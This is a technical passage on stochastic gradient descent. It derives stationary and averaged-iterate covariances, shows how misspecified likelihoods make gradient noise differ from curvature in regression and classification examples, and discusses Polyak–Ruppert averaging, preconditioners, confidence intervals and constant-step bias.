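The Gaussian limit fails at a minimum with no curvature. For example, with the loss θ⁴/4 and constant noise, H = 0 and the Lyapunov equation has no solution. The restoring force near the minimum is so weak that the typical displacement scales as (η/b)^(1/4), which is much larger than the usual √(η/b) when η/b is small. The limiting density is proportional to the exponential of a negative multiple of θ⁴, so it has a flatter top and thinner tails than a Gaussian. Wang and colleagues prove limits of this kind, called Gibbs distributions, for convex losses under additional stability assumptions.

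For ordinary minima, the main restriction in the bounds of Seo and of Wang and colleagues is that the noise distribution must not depend on θ. This condition holds when estimating a mean with the squared loss, but it fails even for linear regression, where changing the parameters changes the residuals and therefore the gradient noise.

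## Regression and classification with the wrong likelihood

For small models, we can calculate by hand how a wrong likelihood makes H and G differ. The examples below use the small-step formula with a temperature η/b of 0.01. A correct likelihood then gives every parameter a stationary variance of 0.005, whatever the curvature, so any other variance comes from misspecification.

### Fitting a mean

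Suppose we estimate the mean of a random vector z by fitting a Gaussian whose covariance we fix at the identity, while the data actually have covariance S. Up to a constant, this is the squared loss ½‖z − θ‖², for which we already know that H = I and G = S. F is also I. The Lyapunov equation becomes 2Σ = (η/b)S, which gives

Σ = (η/2b)S.

The stationary covariance of the iterates is therefore proportional to the covariance of the data. If the two components of z are uncorrelated with variances 4 and 0.25, the stationary variances are 0.02 and 0.00125. From curvature alone, we would predict 0.005 for both.

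Thomas and colleagues use this model to show that more data doesn't make the covariance of the gradients converge to I. As the dataset grows, the estimate converges to the true mean, but the covariance of the gradients converges to S.

If we instead fit a Gaussian with the right covariance, the loss becomes ½(z − θ)ᵀS⁻¹(z − θ), so H = S⁻¹ and G = S⁻¹SS⁻¹ = S⁻¹. Because H and G are equal, the iterates spread equally in every direction. The choice of likelihood changes how SGD moves around the minimum but not the minimum itself, which is the sample mean on any dataset for both losses. It also doesn't change the minimum's sampling error, because the sandwich covariance is S in both cases.

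Here, whether G = H depends only on the covariance of the data. If the data are skewed or heavy-tailed but have covariance I, then G = H even though the Gaussian model is wrong. A correct likelihood is sufficient for G = H but not necessary.

### Least squares with equal and unequal noise

Linear regression with the loss ½(y − xᵀθ)² corresponds to a Gaussian model for y with variance 1. Write r = y − xᵀθ⋆ for the residual at the minimum. The gradient there is −rx and the second derivative is xxᵀ, so

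H = E[xxᵀ] and G = E[r²xxᵀ].

If the true mean is linear and the noise variance is σ² at every x, we can take σ² outside the average and get G = σ²H. The iterates then have the same variance, (η/2b)σ², in every direction. *Assumption Lean Regression* (2018) gives the corresponding result for the sampling covariance, where the sandwich formula reduces to the textbook formula σ²H⁻¹ under the same conditions.

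Dividing the loss by σ² removes this mismatch of scale, because it divides H by σ² and G by σ⁴, which makes them equal. More generally, if G = cH, dividing the loss by c makes them equal, so the mismatch comes only from the units in which the loss is measured.

Thomas and colleagues show that when y is a vector, G is proportional to H if the noise also has the same variance in every output and no correlation between outputs. If the variances differ, the coefficients that predict a noisier output spread out more, even if the noise doesn't depend on x.

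Unequal noise across inputs causes a mismatch of shape. Take two independent standard normal inputs and let the noise variance be 1 + x₁². The curvature matrix is still H = I. The noise matrix has diagonal entries

G₁₁ = E[(1 + x₁²)x₁²] = 1 + 3 = 4

G₂₂ = E[(1 + x₁²)x₂²] = 1 + 1 = 2

and zeros elsewhere, because the fourth moment of a standard normal variable is 3. The noise is strongest when x₁ is far from zero, and on those examples the gradient also pushes hardest on the first coefficient. On the second coefficient, the noise acts as if it had its average variance, 2.

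The stationary covariance is Σ = diag(0.02, 0.01), although the loss is equally curved in both directions. If we assumed constant noise, we would estimate a single variance of 2 and predict 0.01 for both coefficients, which is right for the second but half the true value for the first. Any other single variance would also predict equal spreads. We can instead estimate G directly by averaging r²xxᵀ over the data, without modeling how the noise varies. This average is the middle factor of the usual sandwich estimator.

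*Models as Approximations I* (2014) measures the same kind of error in standard errors. It takes the true large-sample variance of a coefficient and divides it by the variance one would calculate from constant noise. For uncorrelated inputs with mean zero, this ratio is

E[r²xⱼ²] / (E[r²] E[xⱼ²]).

In the example, the ratio is 2 for the first coefficient and 1 for the second. The same ratio applies to SGD's stationary variances, because both kinds of variance are proportional to Gⱼⱼ when the inputs are uncorrelated. The ratio falls below 1 when the noise is strongest near the centre of an input's range, so assuming constant noise can also overstate the spread. *Models as Approximations I* warns that a ratio of 1 does not prove that the model is correct. The second coefficient here has a ratio of 1 despite the unequal noise.

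### Repairing the likelihood with weights

If we knew that the noise variance was 1 + x₁², we could divide each squared residual by it. This is weighted least squares, which uses the correct Gaussian likelihood for these data. Both matrices become E[xxᵀ/(1 + x₁²)], which is about diag(0.34, 0.66), and the stationary variances return to 0.005.

The weights also improve the estimate. They reduce the sandwich covariance from diag(4, 2) to about diag(2.9, 1.5), so estimates from a dataset of a given size have roughly a quarter less variance. In the mean example, by contrast, correcting the covariance left the estimate unchanged.

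In practice the variance function is usually unknown. Young and Shah (2024), in *Sandwich regression for accurate and robust estimation*, study models for grouped and repeated measurements in which only the conditional mean has a specified form. Standard methods also need an assumed conditional covariance, and a wrong one can make the estimates less precise. Young and Shah search a parametric class of estimators for the one with the smallest variance. Minimizing that variance is a different goal from making G equal H.

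### Noise that grows away from the minimum

The gradient noise in least squares isn't constant, because the residuals change with θ. For standard normal inputs, averaging over the stationary distribution replaces G with

G + Σ + tr(Σ)I.

In the example with unequal noise, this raises the entry of 4 by about 0.05 and the entry of 2 by about 0.04. The stationary variances rise by about 1% and 2%, which is negligible compared with the factor of two from ignoring the unequal noise.

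The effect can be much larger with many inputs. In *Parallelizing Stochastic Gradient Descent for Least Squares Regression*, Jain, Kakade and colleagues (2016) construct a problem with d Gaussian inputs in which the curvature is 1 in the first direction and 1/d in each of the others. The noise matrix has an entry of 1 in the first direction and 1/(d(d − 1)) in each of the others. They run SGD with a batch size of 1 and average the later iterates. To keep the best possible rate of error, the step size can be at most about 4/d. If the noise is instead proportional to the curvature, their theory allows a step size of about 0.25 for any d. With 100 inputs, misspecification lowers the allowed step size from about 0.25 to at most about 0.04.

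The difference arises because the iterates spread widely along the first direction, which enlarges the residuals and adds noise of about η/(2d) in every other direction. Those directions originally had noise of about 1/d², so the added noise is negligible only if η is well below 2/d. When G is proportional to H, the other directions already have noise of order 1/d, and the added noise is a modest fraction of that.

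SGD doesn't diverge at step sizes just above this limit. As Jain and colleagues point out, the threshold for divergence depends on the inputs and the batch size but not on G. A run with too large a step size can therefore look stable while its average is less accurate than it should be.

To measure how far a problem departs from the well-specified case, Jain and colleagues solve the Lyapunov equation and divide the solution's largest eigenvalue by its average eigenvalue. This ratio is 1 when the iterates spread equally in all directions and can be as large as d. In the two-input example, it is 0.02/0.015, or 4/3.

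### A wrong mean adds noise too

So far the fitted line has matched the true mean. If it doesn't, write u(x) for the true mean of y at x minus the fitted value, and σ²(x) for the noise variance. The noise averages to zero at each x, so

E[r² | x] = σ²(x) + u(x)².

*Models as Approximations I* uses this decomposition to show that a nonlinear true regression function affects the sandwich covariance in the same way as noise whose variance depends on x. The same applies to SGD, because G is the average of (σ²(x) + u(x)²)xxᵀ.

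One of the simulated regressions in Kunstner and colleagues makes a convenient example. The input x is standard normal, the noise has variance 1, and the true mean is x + ½x². If we fit a straight line with an intercept, the best line is ½ + x, which leaves u(x) = ½(x² − 1). Then H = I and

G = diag(1 + 0.5, 1 + 2.5) = diag(1.5, 3.5),

where the first entry belongs to the intercept and the second to the slope. The stationary variances are 0.0075 and 0.0175. The slope suffers more because the line fits worst at extreme values of x, where an example has the most influence on the slope.

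If we removed all the noise from the labels, G would still be diag(0.5, 2.5), because the noise in G comes from sampling examples. x would determine y exactly, but SGD would keep moving because each batch pulls the line toward a different part of the curve.

A wrong mean also changes what the fitted parameter stands for. *Models as Approximations II* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2016) calls a fitted quantity well specified if its value doesn't depend on the distribution of the inputs. By this definition, the coefficients in the example with unequal noise are well specified, because the true mean is linear. SGD fluctuates around the right values in that example, but with a spread that curvature doesn't predict. In the curved example, moving the centre of the inputs from 0 to 1 would change the slope of the best line from 1 to 2, so that slope is not well specified.

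### Logistic regression

Logistic regression models a label y that is 0 or 1. The fitted probability that y = 1 is p = 1/(1 + e^(−xᵀθ)), and the loss is −log p if y = 1 and −log(1 − p) if y = 0. Differentiating once gives (p − y)x, and differentiating again gives p(1 − p)xxᵀ, which doesn't contain y. Hence

H = F = E[p(1 − p)xxᵀ].

For G we need the average of (y − p)² at each x. Let π be the true probability that y = 1. Then

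E[(y − p)² | x] = π(1 − p)² + (1 − π)p² = π − 2πp + p².

Subtracting p(1 − p) leaves (π − p) − 2p(π − p), which factorises:

G − H = E[(π − p)(1 − 2p)xxᵀ].

The product (π − p)(1 − 2p) is positive when p is above ½ and π is below p, or when p is below ½ and π is above p. In both cases the model is overconfident, meaning that its prediction is more extreme than the truth. Overconfident predictions therefore raise the noise above the curvature, and underconfident ones lower it below the curvature. At p = ½ the noise equals the curvature for any π, because the squared residual is ¼ whichever label occurs.

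The empirical Fisher matrix can look like a good approximation to the Fisher matrix early in training even when it is a poor one. Kunstner and colleagues note that starting logistic regression at θ = 0 favours the empirical Fisher matrix, because every fitted probability is then ½ and the two matrices coincide. The matrices can differ later in training.

A model with a single slope and no intercept shows both directions of the mismatch. Let x be 1 or 2 equally often, and suppose the fitted slope is log 3, which gives fitted probabilities of 0.75 and 0.9. For this slope to be the minimum, the average gradient must be zero, so

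(π₁ − 0.75) + 2(π₂ − 0.9) = 0,

where π₁ and π₂ are the true probabilities at x = 1 and x = 2. Many pairs satisfy this condition, and the table compares three of them.

| True probabilities at x = 1 and 2 | H | G | G/H | Stationary variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75, 0.90 (correct model) | 0.274 | 0.274 | 1.00 | 0.0050 |
| 0.65, 0.95 | 0.274 | 0.219 | 0.80 | 0.0040 |
| 0.95, 0.80 | 0.274 | 0.384 | 1.40 | 0.0070 |

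In the second row, the model is overconfident at x = 1 and underconfident at x = 2. G falls below H because the formula multiplies the errors at x = 2 by x² = 4, which gives them more weight. In the third row, the errors are reversed and larger. The true probability falls as x increases while the fitted probability rises, but the fitted slope and the curvature are the same as before.

G/H ranges from about 0.60 to 1.50 over all the true probabilities that lead to this fit. We need the labels to find where in that range the ratio lies, because the fitted model is the same throughout. With an intercept, the model could match any pair of probabilities exactly, and G would equal H.

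As in the regression with a curved mean, the fitted slope depends on how often each input occurs. If the true probabilities are 0.65 at input 1 and 0.95 at input 2, the slope would be about 0.62 if nearly all the inputs were 1, and about 1.47 if nearly all were 2.

In classification, the logistic model is correct if the inputs within each class are Gaussian and both classes have the same covariance, because the quadratic terms in the log-odds then cancel, leaving a linear function of x. Kunstner and colleagues break the equal-covariance condition in two datasets. In one, the classes have covariances 3I and I. In the other, the two inputs have correlation −0.6 in one class and +0.6 in the other. In both datasets, G approximates F poorly at the minimum, whereas it approximates F well when the covariances match.

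### When a correct mean is enough

Linear, logistic and Poisson regression fit into a common form. Ignoring terms without θ, the loss for one example is A(xᵀθ) − y xᵀθ, where A is a fixed convex function. The first derivative of A is the fitted mean of y, and its second derivative is the variance V(x) that the model assigns to y. This variance is 1 for the linear model, p(1 − p) for the logistic model, and the fitted mean itself for the Poisson model. If v(x) is the true variance and u(x) is again the error in the mean,

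G − H = E[(v(x) + u(x)² − V(x))xxᵀ].

G therefore equals H if the model has the right mean and variance at every x, even if it gets other features of the distribution, such as skewness, wrong.

A binary label that equals 1 with probability π has mean π and variance π(1 − π), so its mean determines its variance. If the fitted probabilities are right, the variance is right too, and G = H. In linear regression the mean doesn't determine the variance, so G can differ from H even when the fitted mean is right, as in the example with unequal noise.

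Like the model for binary labels, the Poisson model for counts ties the variance to the mean, but real counts often vary more than it allows, which is called overdispersion. Suppose half the examples come from each of two groups with mean counts of 2 and 10, and we fit the log of each group's rate as a separate parameter. The fitted means are exactly right and H = diag(1, 5). If the true variance is the mean plus half its square, the groups have variances of 4 and 60, so G = diag(2, 30). The stationary variances are 0.01 and 0.03, whereas both would be 0.005 if the Poisson model were correct. If the variance were three times the mean in both groups, G would be 3H, so G and H would differ only in scale.

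G and H can also be equal by accident. They are equal whenever the average of (v + u² − V)xxᵀ is zero, so positive and negative values of v + u² − V at different inputs can cancel. With one standard normal input and no intercept, a noise variance of x²/3 gives G = E[x⁴]/3 = 1, the same as H, although the noise variance is far from constant. A different input distribution would usually make G and H unequal.

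### Equal curvature and Fisher information

H equals F in all the models above. In a generalised linear model, where some function of the mean is linear in x, this equality requires the canonical link, the choice of function that gives the loss A(xᵀθ) − y xᵀθ. Thomas and colleagues attribute the equality to all generalised linear models, without this restriction.

Probit regression is a generalised linear model that lacks this property. It replaces the logistic curve with Φ, the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. At xᵀθ = 1, the second derivative of the loss with respect to xᵀθ is 0.37 if y = 1 and 0.80 if y = 0. The average curvature therefore depends on how often each label occurs. If the true probabilities differ from the fitted ones, H can differ from F as well as from G.

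In a nonlinear model such as a neural network, H contains another term even with the canonical loss, an average of the second derivatives of the model's outputs, weighted by the residuals. Kunstner and colleagues bound the distance between H and F by the size of the residuals and the smoothness of the model. Small residuals therefore make H and F agree, but they also shrink G toward zero.

### An experiment with probit data

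Zantedeschi and Muthuraman test the noise covariance under misspecification. They generate 50,000 binary labels from a probit model, fit a logistic regression, and compute the covariance G of the individual gradients at the fitted parameter. They then draw 800 mini-batches of size b = 256 and compare the variances of the mini-batch gradients with the diagonal of G/b. The relative difference is about 0.05.

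This is as close as the experiment could be expected to get, because a variance estimated from 800 roughly Gaussian draws has a typical relative error of √(2/800), which is also 0.05. The finite-dataset correction is only about 0.5%. The result agrees well with the formula Cov(g) = G/b, which follows from the sampling and doesn't depend on whether the model is correct.

They also conclude that the score covariance G, rather than curvature alone, governs the fluctuations. The experiment doesn't test this, because they don't report the gap between H and G, which was probably small. After rescaling, a logistic curve stays within about 0.01 of the probit curve everywhere, so π − p is tiny, while the factor p(1 − p) in the curvature can be as large as 0.25. Unless the coefficients were large enough to make most predictions extreme, H and G probably differed by no more than a few per cent, in which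 case H/b would have matched the measurements about as well.

The regression with noise variance 1 + x₁² would be a better test of the two predictions. The first diagonal entry of G is four times that of H and the second is twice that of H, so 800 mini-batches would easily distinguish them.

### How far apart the matrices can be

The χ² bound of Thomas and colleagues covers all three pairs of matrices. With D = ∫ (q − p)²/p for the divergence and the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared entries) for distance, they state that

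‖F − H‖² ≤ β₁D, ‖F − G‖² ≤ β₂D and ‖G − H‖² ≤ (β₁ + β₂)D.

Here β₁ and β₂ bound the mean squared norms of ∇²ℓ and ∇ℓ∇ℓᵀ, respectively, when the model generates the data.

The proof uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. F and G average the same matrix ∇ℓ∇ℓᵀ over different densities, so each entry of F − G is an integral of (p − q) times an entry of that matrix. The integrand is the product of (p − q)/√p and √p times the entry, so the square of the integral is at most D times the model's average of the squared entry. Summing over the entries gives the second bound, and replacing ∇ℓ∇ℓᵀ with ∇²ℓ gives the first. The same argument gives the third bound with constant β₁ + β₂ if each example's loss is convex, as in the regression models above, and with twice that constant otherwise.

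For logistic regression the divergence is

D = E[(π − p)²/(p(1 − p))].

In the single-slope example, D is 0.041 for true probabilities of 0.65 and 0.95, and 0.162 for 0.95 and 0.80. The second bound limits the distance between G and F to 0.15 in the first case and 0.30 in the second. The actual distances are 0.055 and 0.11, so the bound is nearly three times the actual distance in both cases. The bound gives no information when D is infinite. This happens if we fit a standard normal model to data from a Laplace distribution with variance 1, because the Laplace tails are much heavier, even though G = H in this example.

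Rare events can make D large even when the loss is low. Suppose an event has a true probability of one in a thousand at some input and the model gives it a probability of one in a million. The expected loss at that input is then only about 0.006 higher than with a perfect prediction, but the contribution to D is about 1. If the model's probability drops to one in a billion, the extra loss roughly doubles to 0.013, while the contribution to D rises to about 1,000. In the small image classifiers that Thomas and colleagues trained, F and G were sometimes far apart even when the training loss was low.

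The stationary covariance Σ depends on the size of G relative to H, so a small absolute distance between them isn't enough either. For the one-in-a-million prediction, the input contributes only about 0.001xxᵀ to G, but it contributes a thousand times less to H. If most inputs that determine some parameter have predictions like this, the parameter's stationary variance can be hundreds of times larger than the value predicted from curvature, even though G and H are both close to zero.

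## Averaging the iterates: where the full sandwich appears

Because SGD with a constant step size wanders around the minimum, the average of many iterates is usually much closer to the minimum than the last one. Write θ̄ for the average of T successive iterates. If every step uses fresh examples, its covariance over a long run is approximately

Cov(θ̄) ≈ H⁻¹GH⁻¹/(bT).

This is the sandwich formula for a fitted parameter, with n replaced by bT, the number of examples SGD has processed. The covariance of the last iterate has a different form, but this formula follows directly from it.

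### From one iterate to the average

Successive iterates are correlated, so the variance of their average depends on the covariances between iterates at different times. For a long run, T·Cov(θ̄) approaches the sum of these covariances over all time lags, positive and negative.

Take the quadratic loss with constant noise. Each step multiplies the displacement from the minimum by I − ηH and adds independent noise, so the covariance between iterates k steps apart is (I − ηH)ᵏΣ. Summing this geometric series over k = 0, 1, 2, … gives (1/η)H⁻¹Σ. The negative lags contribute the transpose, and lag zero must count only once, so

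T·Cov(θ̄) → (1/η)(H⁻¹Σ + ΣH⁻¹) − Σ.

Now take the exact equation for the stationary covariance, HΣ + ΣH − ηHΣH = (η/b)G, and multiply it by H⁻¹ on both sides:

H⁻¹Σ + ΣH⁻¹ − ηΣ = (η/b)H⁻¹GH⁻¹.

The left side is η times the limit above, so dividing by η gives T·Cov(θ̄) → H⁻¹GH⁻¹/b. The step size cancels exactly, as long as it is stable. If we start from the small-step Lyapunov equation instead, the ηΣ term is missing from both calculations, but the answer is the same.

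The step size η cancels because halving it halves the initial displacement from each noise term but makes that displacement last twice as long. A noise term ξ first moves the iterate by −ηξ, and this displacement then decays over the following steps. Over all those steps, the displacements sum to −η(ηH)⁻¹ξ = −H⁻¹ξ.

Averaging also removes the effect of decay speed on correlations. In the earlier two-parameter example with H = diag(1, 0.1), the correlation between the two coordinates was 0.5 in the noise but only 0.29 in the last iterate. In the average, it is 0.5 again.

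*Lower Bounds on Inference Complexity for Polyak-Ruppert Averaged Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) credits the limit to Ruppert (1988) and to Polyak and Juditsky (1992), whose results are for steps that shrink over time. The method is usually called Polyak–Ruppert averaging. For a fixed step size, Li, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Statistical inference using SGD*, give a short argument from the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process and then a proof that also covers non-quadratic losses. Their error bound vanishes if, as the run length T grows, the step size η shrinks so that ηT still grows but η²T goes to zero. They suspected that only their method of proof required η²T to go to zero, since larger constant steps worked well in their experiments.

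### Telling the three covariances apart

| Quantity | Covariance | With one parameter | What makes it smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last iterate | Σ, from HΣ + ΣH = (η/b)G | (η/2b) · G/H | a smaller η/b |
| Average of T iterates | H⁻¹GH⁻¹/(bT) | G/(bTH²) | a longer run |
| Fitted parameter | H⁻¹GH⁻¹/n | G/(nH²) | more data |

We can check any formula against the third column. If we halve the curvature and keep the noise fixed, the variance of the last iterate doubles and the variance of the average quadruples, so a formula for the last iterate that contains G/H² must be wrong.

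The first variance divided by the second is ηHT/2, roughly the number of independent iterates that T steps are equivalent to. With η = 0.1, 10,000 steps are equivalent to about 500 independent iterates in a direction of curvature 1, but only about 50 in a direction of curvature 0.1.

When a run samples with replacement from a fixed dataset, the last two rows of the table describe separate errors. The average approaches the minimum θ̂ of the training loss, but θ̂ has its own sampling error. The total covariance is therefore about H⁻¹GH⁻¹(1/n + 1/(bT)), and a longer run reduces only the 1/(bT) term.

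At least one recent paper mixes up the forms. *Edge of Stochastic Stability* (Andreyev and Beneventano, 2024) studies neural networks trained near the point where SGD becomes unstable. For a quadratic problem with a batch size of 1, an appendix gives the covariance of the last iterate as (η/2)H⁻¹GH⁻¹, where H is half the curvature matrix. For the loss c(θ − z)², where the data z have variance v, that formula gives a variance of 2ηv for every c, while the exact recursion gives ηcv/(1 − ηc), which increases with c.

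The mistake doesn't affect their result about noise-driven oscillation, which uses the correct Lyapunov equation from another appendix. The result is that when SGD is oscillating around a minimum, the average of gᵀHg divided by the mean squared norm of the full gradient is about 2/η, where g is the mini-batch gradient and H is now the full curvature matrix. Multiplying the Lyapunov equation by H and taking traces gives 2tr(HΣH) = (η/b)tr(HG), from which the result follows. With a sandwich in place of Σ, the ratio would generally not be 2/η.

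A different confusion appears in an earlier version of *Fisher-Geometric Diffusion in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Zantedeschi and Muthuraman, 2026), whose abstract equates the covariance of the mini-batch gradient with the "Godambe (sandwich) matrix" for general losses. That covariance is G/b, and the later version contains the warning against this mistake mentioned earlier.

### Why no preconditioner improves the average

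A preconditioner P multiplies the gradient before each step, so the displacement follows

δₜ₊₁ = δₜ − ηP(Hδₜ + ξₜ).

Add this up over T steps and solve for the average displacement:

δ̄ = −H⁻¹ξ̄ + H⁻¹P⁻¹(δ₀ − δ_T)/(ηT),

where ξ̄ is the average of the noise terms. P has dropped out of the first term, whose covariance is H⁻¹GH⁻¹/(bT). The second term depends only on where the run starts and ends. It shrinks as 1/T, faster than the 1/√T of the first term, so any fixed invertible P that keeps SGD stable leads to the same limit.

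For a quadratic loss with additive noise, the first term is exactly the error of the parameter we would get by minimising the loss on the same bT examples. *When Momentum Helps Polyak-Ruppert Averaging* (Suvorikova, Dvinskikh and colleagues, 2026) proves this and extends it to two standard kinds of momentum, heavy ball and Nesterov. Averaged SGD is therefore as accurate as the fitted parameter in the limit, and to do better we would have to change the loss, as weighted least squares does.

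Preconditioning and momentum can still reduce the number of steps needed to approach the limit. Suppose a run starts at a fixed distance from the minimum with a batch size of 1, and let κ be the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. Suvorikova and colleagues find that the effect of the starting point in the flattest direction becomes negligible only when the number of steps is much larger than κ² for plain SGD, or κ for either kind of momentum. If κ = 100, the number of steps must be much larger than 10,000 for plain SGD, or 100 with momentum.

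With the standard tuning, heavy-ball momentum has a drawback in the steepest direction, where the variance of the average exceeds its limit by a fraction of about κ^(3/2)/(8T), or 12.5% after 1,000 steps when κ = 100. For Nesterov's method, the relative error is at most 30√κ/T in every direction.

Large batches make the starting point matter more. If the total number of examples is fixed, doubling the batch size halves the number of steps and doubles the bias from the starting point, while the standard error stays the same. Once this bias equals the half-width of a 95% confidence interval, the interval contains the true value only about half the time, and at twice that bias, less than 3% of the time. For plain SGD, Suvorikova and colleagues find that the bias in the flattest direction becomes comparable to the standard error at a batch size of about √N/(sκ). Here N is the total number of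 examples, and s is the average gradient at the start divided by the standard deviation of one example's gradient, both measured in that direction. With a million examples, κ = 100 and s = 1, this batch size is only 10. Momentum raises it by a factor of about √κ.

### Steps that shrink as 1/t

Another way to stop SGD from wandering is to shrink the step size. With steps of η₀/t, the covariance of the last iterate falls as V/t for some matrix V. Substitute V/t into the covariance recursion:

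V/(t + 1) ≈ (I − η₀H/t)(V/t)(I − η₀H/t) + η₀²G/(bt²).

The left side is about V/t − V/t². Matching the terms in 1/t² gives η₀(HV + VH) − V = (η₀²/b)G, or

(η₀H − ½I)V + V(η₀H − ½I) = (η₀²/b)G.

This is the Lyapunov equation with the curvature term shifted by −½I. The shift appears because the target covariance shrinks while the iterates are converging. If the curvature h in some direction satisfies η₀h < ½, the steps shrink so fast that the error falls more slowly than 1/t.

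With one parameter, V = η₀²G/(b(2η₀H − 1)). V is smallest at η₀ = 1/H, where it equals G/(bH²), the same as with averaging. With several parameters, a single η₀ can't be best in every direction, but using the preconditioner P = H⁻¹ with η₀ = 1 gives V = H⁻¹GH⁻¹/b. Averaging reaches the same covariance without knowledge of H.

Zantedeschi and Muthuraman test the shifted equation on their ten-parameter problem, with curvatures from 1 to 100. They do 800 runs with step sizes of 1.2/(t + 50) and batches of 64, and measure the mean of δᵀHδ, which is twice the excess loss. This mean falls almost exactly as 1/N, where N is the number of examples used. The mean times N levels off near 14.2 for their anisotropic noise and near 14.0 for isotropic noise with the same trace. The shifted equation gives 14.05 for the isotropic case.

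For averaged iterates, the same quantity would level off at tr(H⁻¹G), which is 5.41 for the anisotropic noise. With this schedule, the last iterate therefore needs about 2.6 times as many examples as the average to reach the same loss. Most of the excess comes from the steep directions. The variance is 60 times the best possible where the curvature is 100, but only 3% above the best possible where the curvature is 1, because η₀ = 1.2 is close to ideal there.

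Averaging works with steps that shrink more slowly than 1/t, such as t^(−0.6). These steps stay large enough for the effect of the starting point to fade, and averaging removes the extra noise they add.

### Confidence intervals from SGD runs

The usual way to estimate the covariance of a fitted parameter is to compute H and G and invert H, which takes a lot of computation for large models. Li, Liu and colleagues instead estimate it from the SGD iterates, without computing H or assuming that G = H. They discard the initial iterates, split the rest of the run into segments, and average the iterates in each segment, dropping some between segments to reduce correlation. The segment averages scatter around θ̂ with covariance H⁻¹GH⁻¹/(bt), where t is now the number of iterates averaged per segment. Multiplying their deviations from θ̂ by √(bt/n) changes this covariance to H⁻¹GH⁻¹/n, and the quantiles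 of the rescaled averages give confidence intervals.

Their theorem needs a loss whose restoring force grows at least in proportion to the distance from the minimum. Logistic regression does not satisfy this, so for the theory they add a constant to the loss and minimise the square, which is minimised at the same point. The logistic results below use ordinary SGD.

They test nominal 95% intervals in simulations with ten parameters, using 100 examples for linear regression and 1,000 for logistic regression. The table gives the fraction of intervals that contain the true value, for uncorrelated inputs:

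| Step size | Iterates per segment | Linear regression | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.957 | 0.872 |
| 0.1 | 2,500 | 0.960 | 0.939 |
| 0.02 | 100 | 0.869 | 0.610 |
| 0.004 | 100 | 0.634 | 0.312 |
| 0.004 | 2,500 | 0.916 | 0.860 |

The bootstrap, which refits the model on many resampled datasets, gives 0.941 and 0.932.

The low figures come from segments that are too short for the sandwich to apply. For an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process, an average over t steps has only a fraction 1 − (1 − e^(−x))/x of the sandwich variance, where x = ηht. In the logistic example the curvature h is about ¼, so with η = 0.004 and t = 100, x = 0.1 and the fraction is about 5%. The intervals should then be about 22% of the correct width and cover the truth about a third of the time, close to the measured 31%. For linear regression, h is about 1 and the same calculation predicts 59% coverage,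 against a measured 63%. The step size cancels from the limiting variance, but smaller steps require longer segments to approach that limit.

At η = 0.1, the linear regression intervals are 7% to 9% wider than the bootstrap's, probably mostly because the gradient noise is larger away from the minimum. The average of the iterates has the sandwich covariance with G averaged over the stationary distribution, which widens the intervals by about 8% in this example. So η cancels exactly only if the noise is constant.

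There is also a limit to how accurately any method can estimate the variance from one path. Suppose the step size at step k shrinks as k^(−γ). *Lower Bounds on Inference Complexity for Polyak-Ruppert Averaged Stochastic Gradient Descent* shows that, even for one-parameter quadratic losses, any estimator that uses only the iterates and the step sizes has a worst-case relative error of at least order T^(−(1−γ)/2) after T steps. This makes sense because iterates stay correlated for about T^γ steps, so a run contains only about T^(1−γ) independent stretches, and smaller steps reduce that number.

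### The bias of a constant step size

For a quadratic loss, the iterates are centred on the minimum. Other losses usually shift the centre, and averaging doesn't remove the shift.

In the bus example, the gradient for one gap z is z − 1/λ, and the average gradient must be zero once SGD is stationary. The average of 1/λ over the iterates therefore equals the mean gap, 1/λ⋆. Since 1/λ is convex, the average of λ must be larger than λ⋆, by about Σ/λ⋆.

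If the gaps are exponential with mean 1 and η/b = 0.01, then Σ = 0.005 and the bias is also about 0.005. This hardly matters for the last iterate, whose standard deviation is 0.07. But the standard error of the average is 1/√(bT), which falls to 0.005 after 40,000 examples. In longer runs, the bias exceeds the standard error, and the confidence intervals keep narrowing around the wrong value.

Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent*, analyse a step size that stays constant however long the run is. They assume that the expected loss has curvature of at least μ everywhere and that the per-example gradients are Lipschitz in θ in the mean-square sense, with constant L₂. If η is below 2μ/L₂², the average is asymptotically normal from any starting point. Its covariance is the sum of the autocovariances, and it is centred on the mean of the stationary distribution, which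 may differ from θ⋆.

They expand the difference as ηΔ₁ + η²Δ₂ plus a remainder of order η^(5/2), where Δ₁ and Δ₂ don't depend on η. Richardson–Romberg extrapolation, a method from numerical analysis, cancels the first two terms by running SGD at three step sizes and combining the averages with suitable weights. Their better variance estimator, which updates as the run proceeds, has a mean squared error of order (log T)/T. In simulations of linear regression and lightly regularised logistic regression, the coverage of the resulting intervals approaches the nominal level as the run gets longer. The intervals are built to cover the centre of the combined iterates, though, so their coverage of θ⋆ depends on the remaining bias being small.

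In *Strong Gaussian Approximation of Constant Learning Rate SGD*, Keslin and Wu (2026) work with θ⋆ directly, using a step size that is constant within a run but smaller for longer runs. Relative to the standard error, the bias scales as η√T and the effect of the starting point as 1/(η√T). These are reciprocals, so no step size makes both vanish.

One remedy is to discard the early iterates, which removes the effect of the starting point and allows a step size well below 1/√T. The other is to extrapolate from two runs by taking twice the average at step size η minus the average at 2η. This cancels the leading bias and allows a step size well above 1/√T. Both runs should use the same examples in the same order, so that the two averages, and therefore their combination, have nearly the same error, −H⁻¹ξ̄. With independent examples, the covariances would add with weights 4 and 1, making the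 result five times as large.

Keslin and Wu check the extrapolation on a regularised logistic regression with about 262,000 iterates and a step size of 1/128. The extrapolation should shift the average by 0.22335 in units of 1/√T, and the simulated shift is 0.22298, which is close enough to confirm the leading bias term.

We can estimate H and G during the run by averaging the Hessians and the outer products of the gradients at successive iterates. These estimates converge to the correct matrices if the step size η goes to zero while ηT grows. The sandwich formula then gives confidence intervals for the average, and the Lyapunov equation gives the spread of a single iterate. With a larger critical value, the intervals remain valid at all times after a fixed fraction of the run, so we can look at the path before deciding when to stop.

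## Newton steps, natural gradient and other preconditioners

A preconditioner has a large effect on the covariance of the last iterate, but it doesn't change the limiting covariance of the averaged iterates. Depending on the choice of P, the last iterate's covariance can have the sandwich shape H⁻¹GH⁻¹, the curvature-only shape H⁻¹, or something in between.

### The preconditioned equation

If P is symmetric and positive definite, the displacement follows δₜ₊₁ = (I − ηPH)δₜ − ηPξₜ. Setting successive covariances equal gives

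PHΣ + ΣHP − ηPHΣHP = (η/b)PGP.

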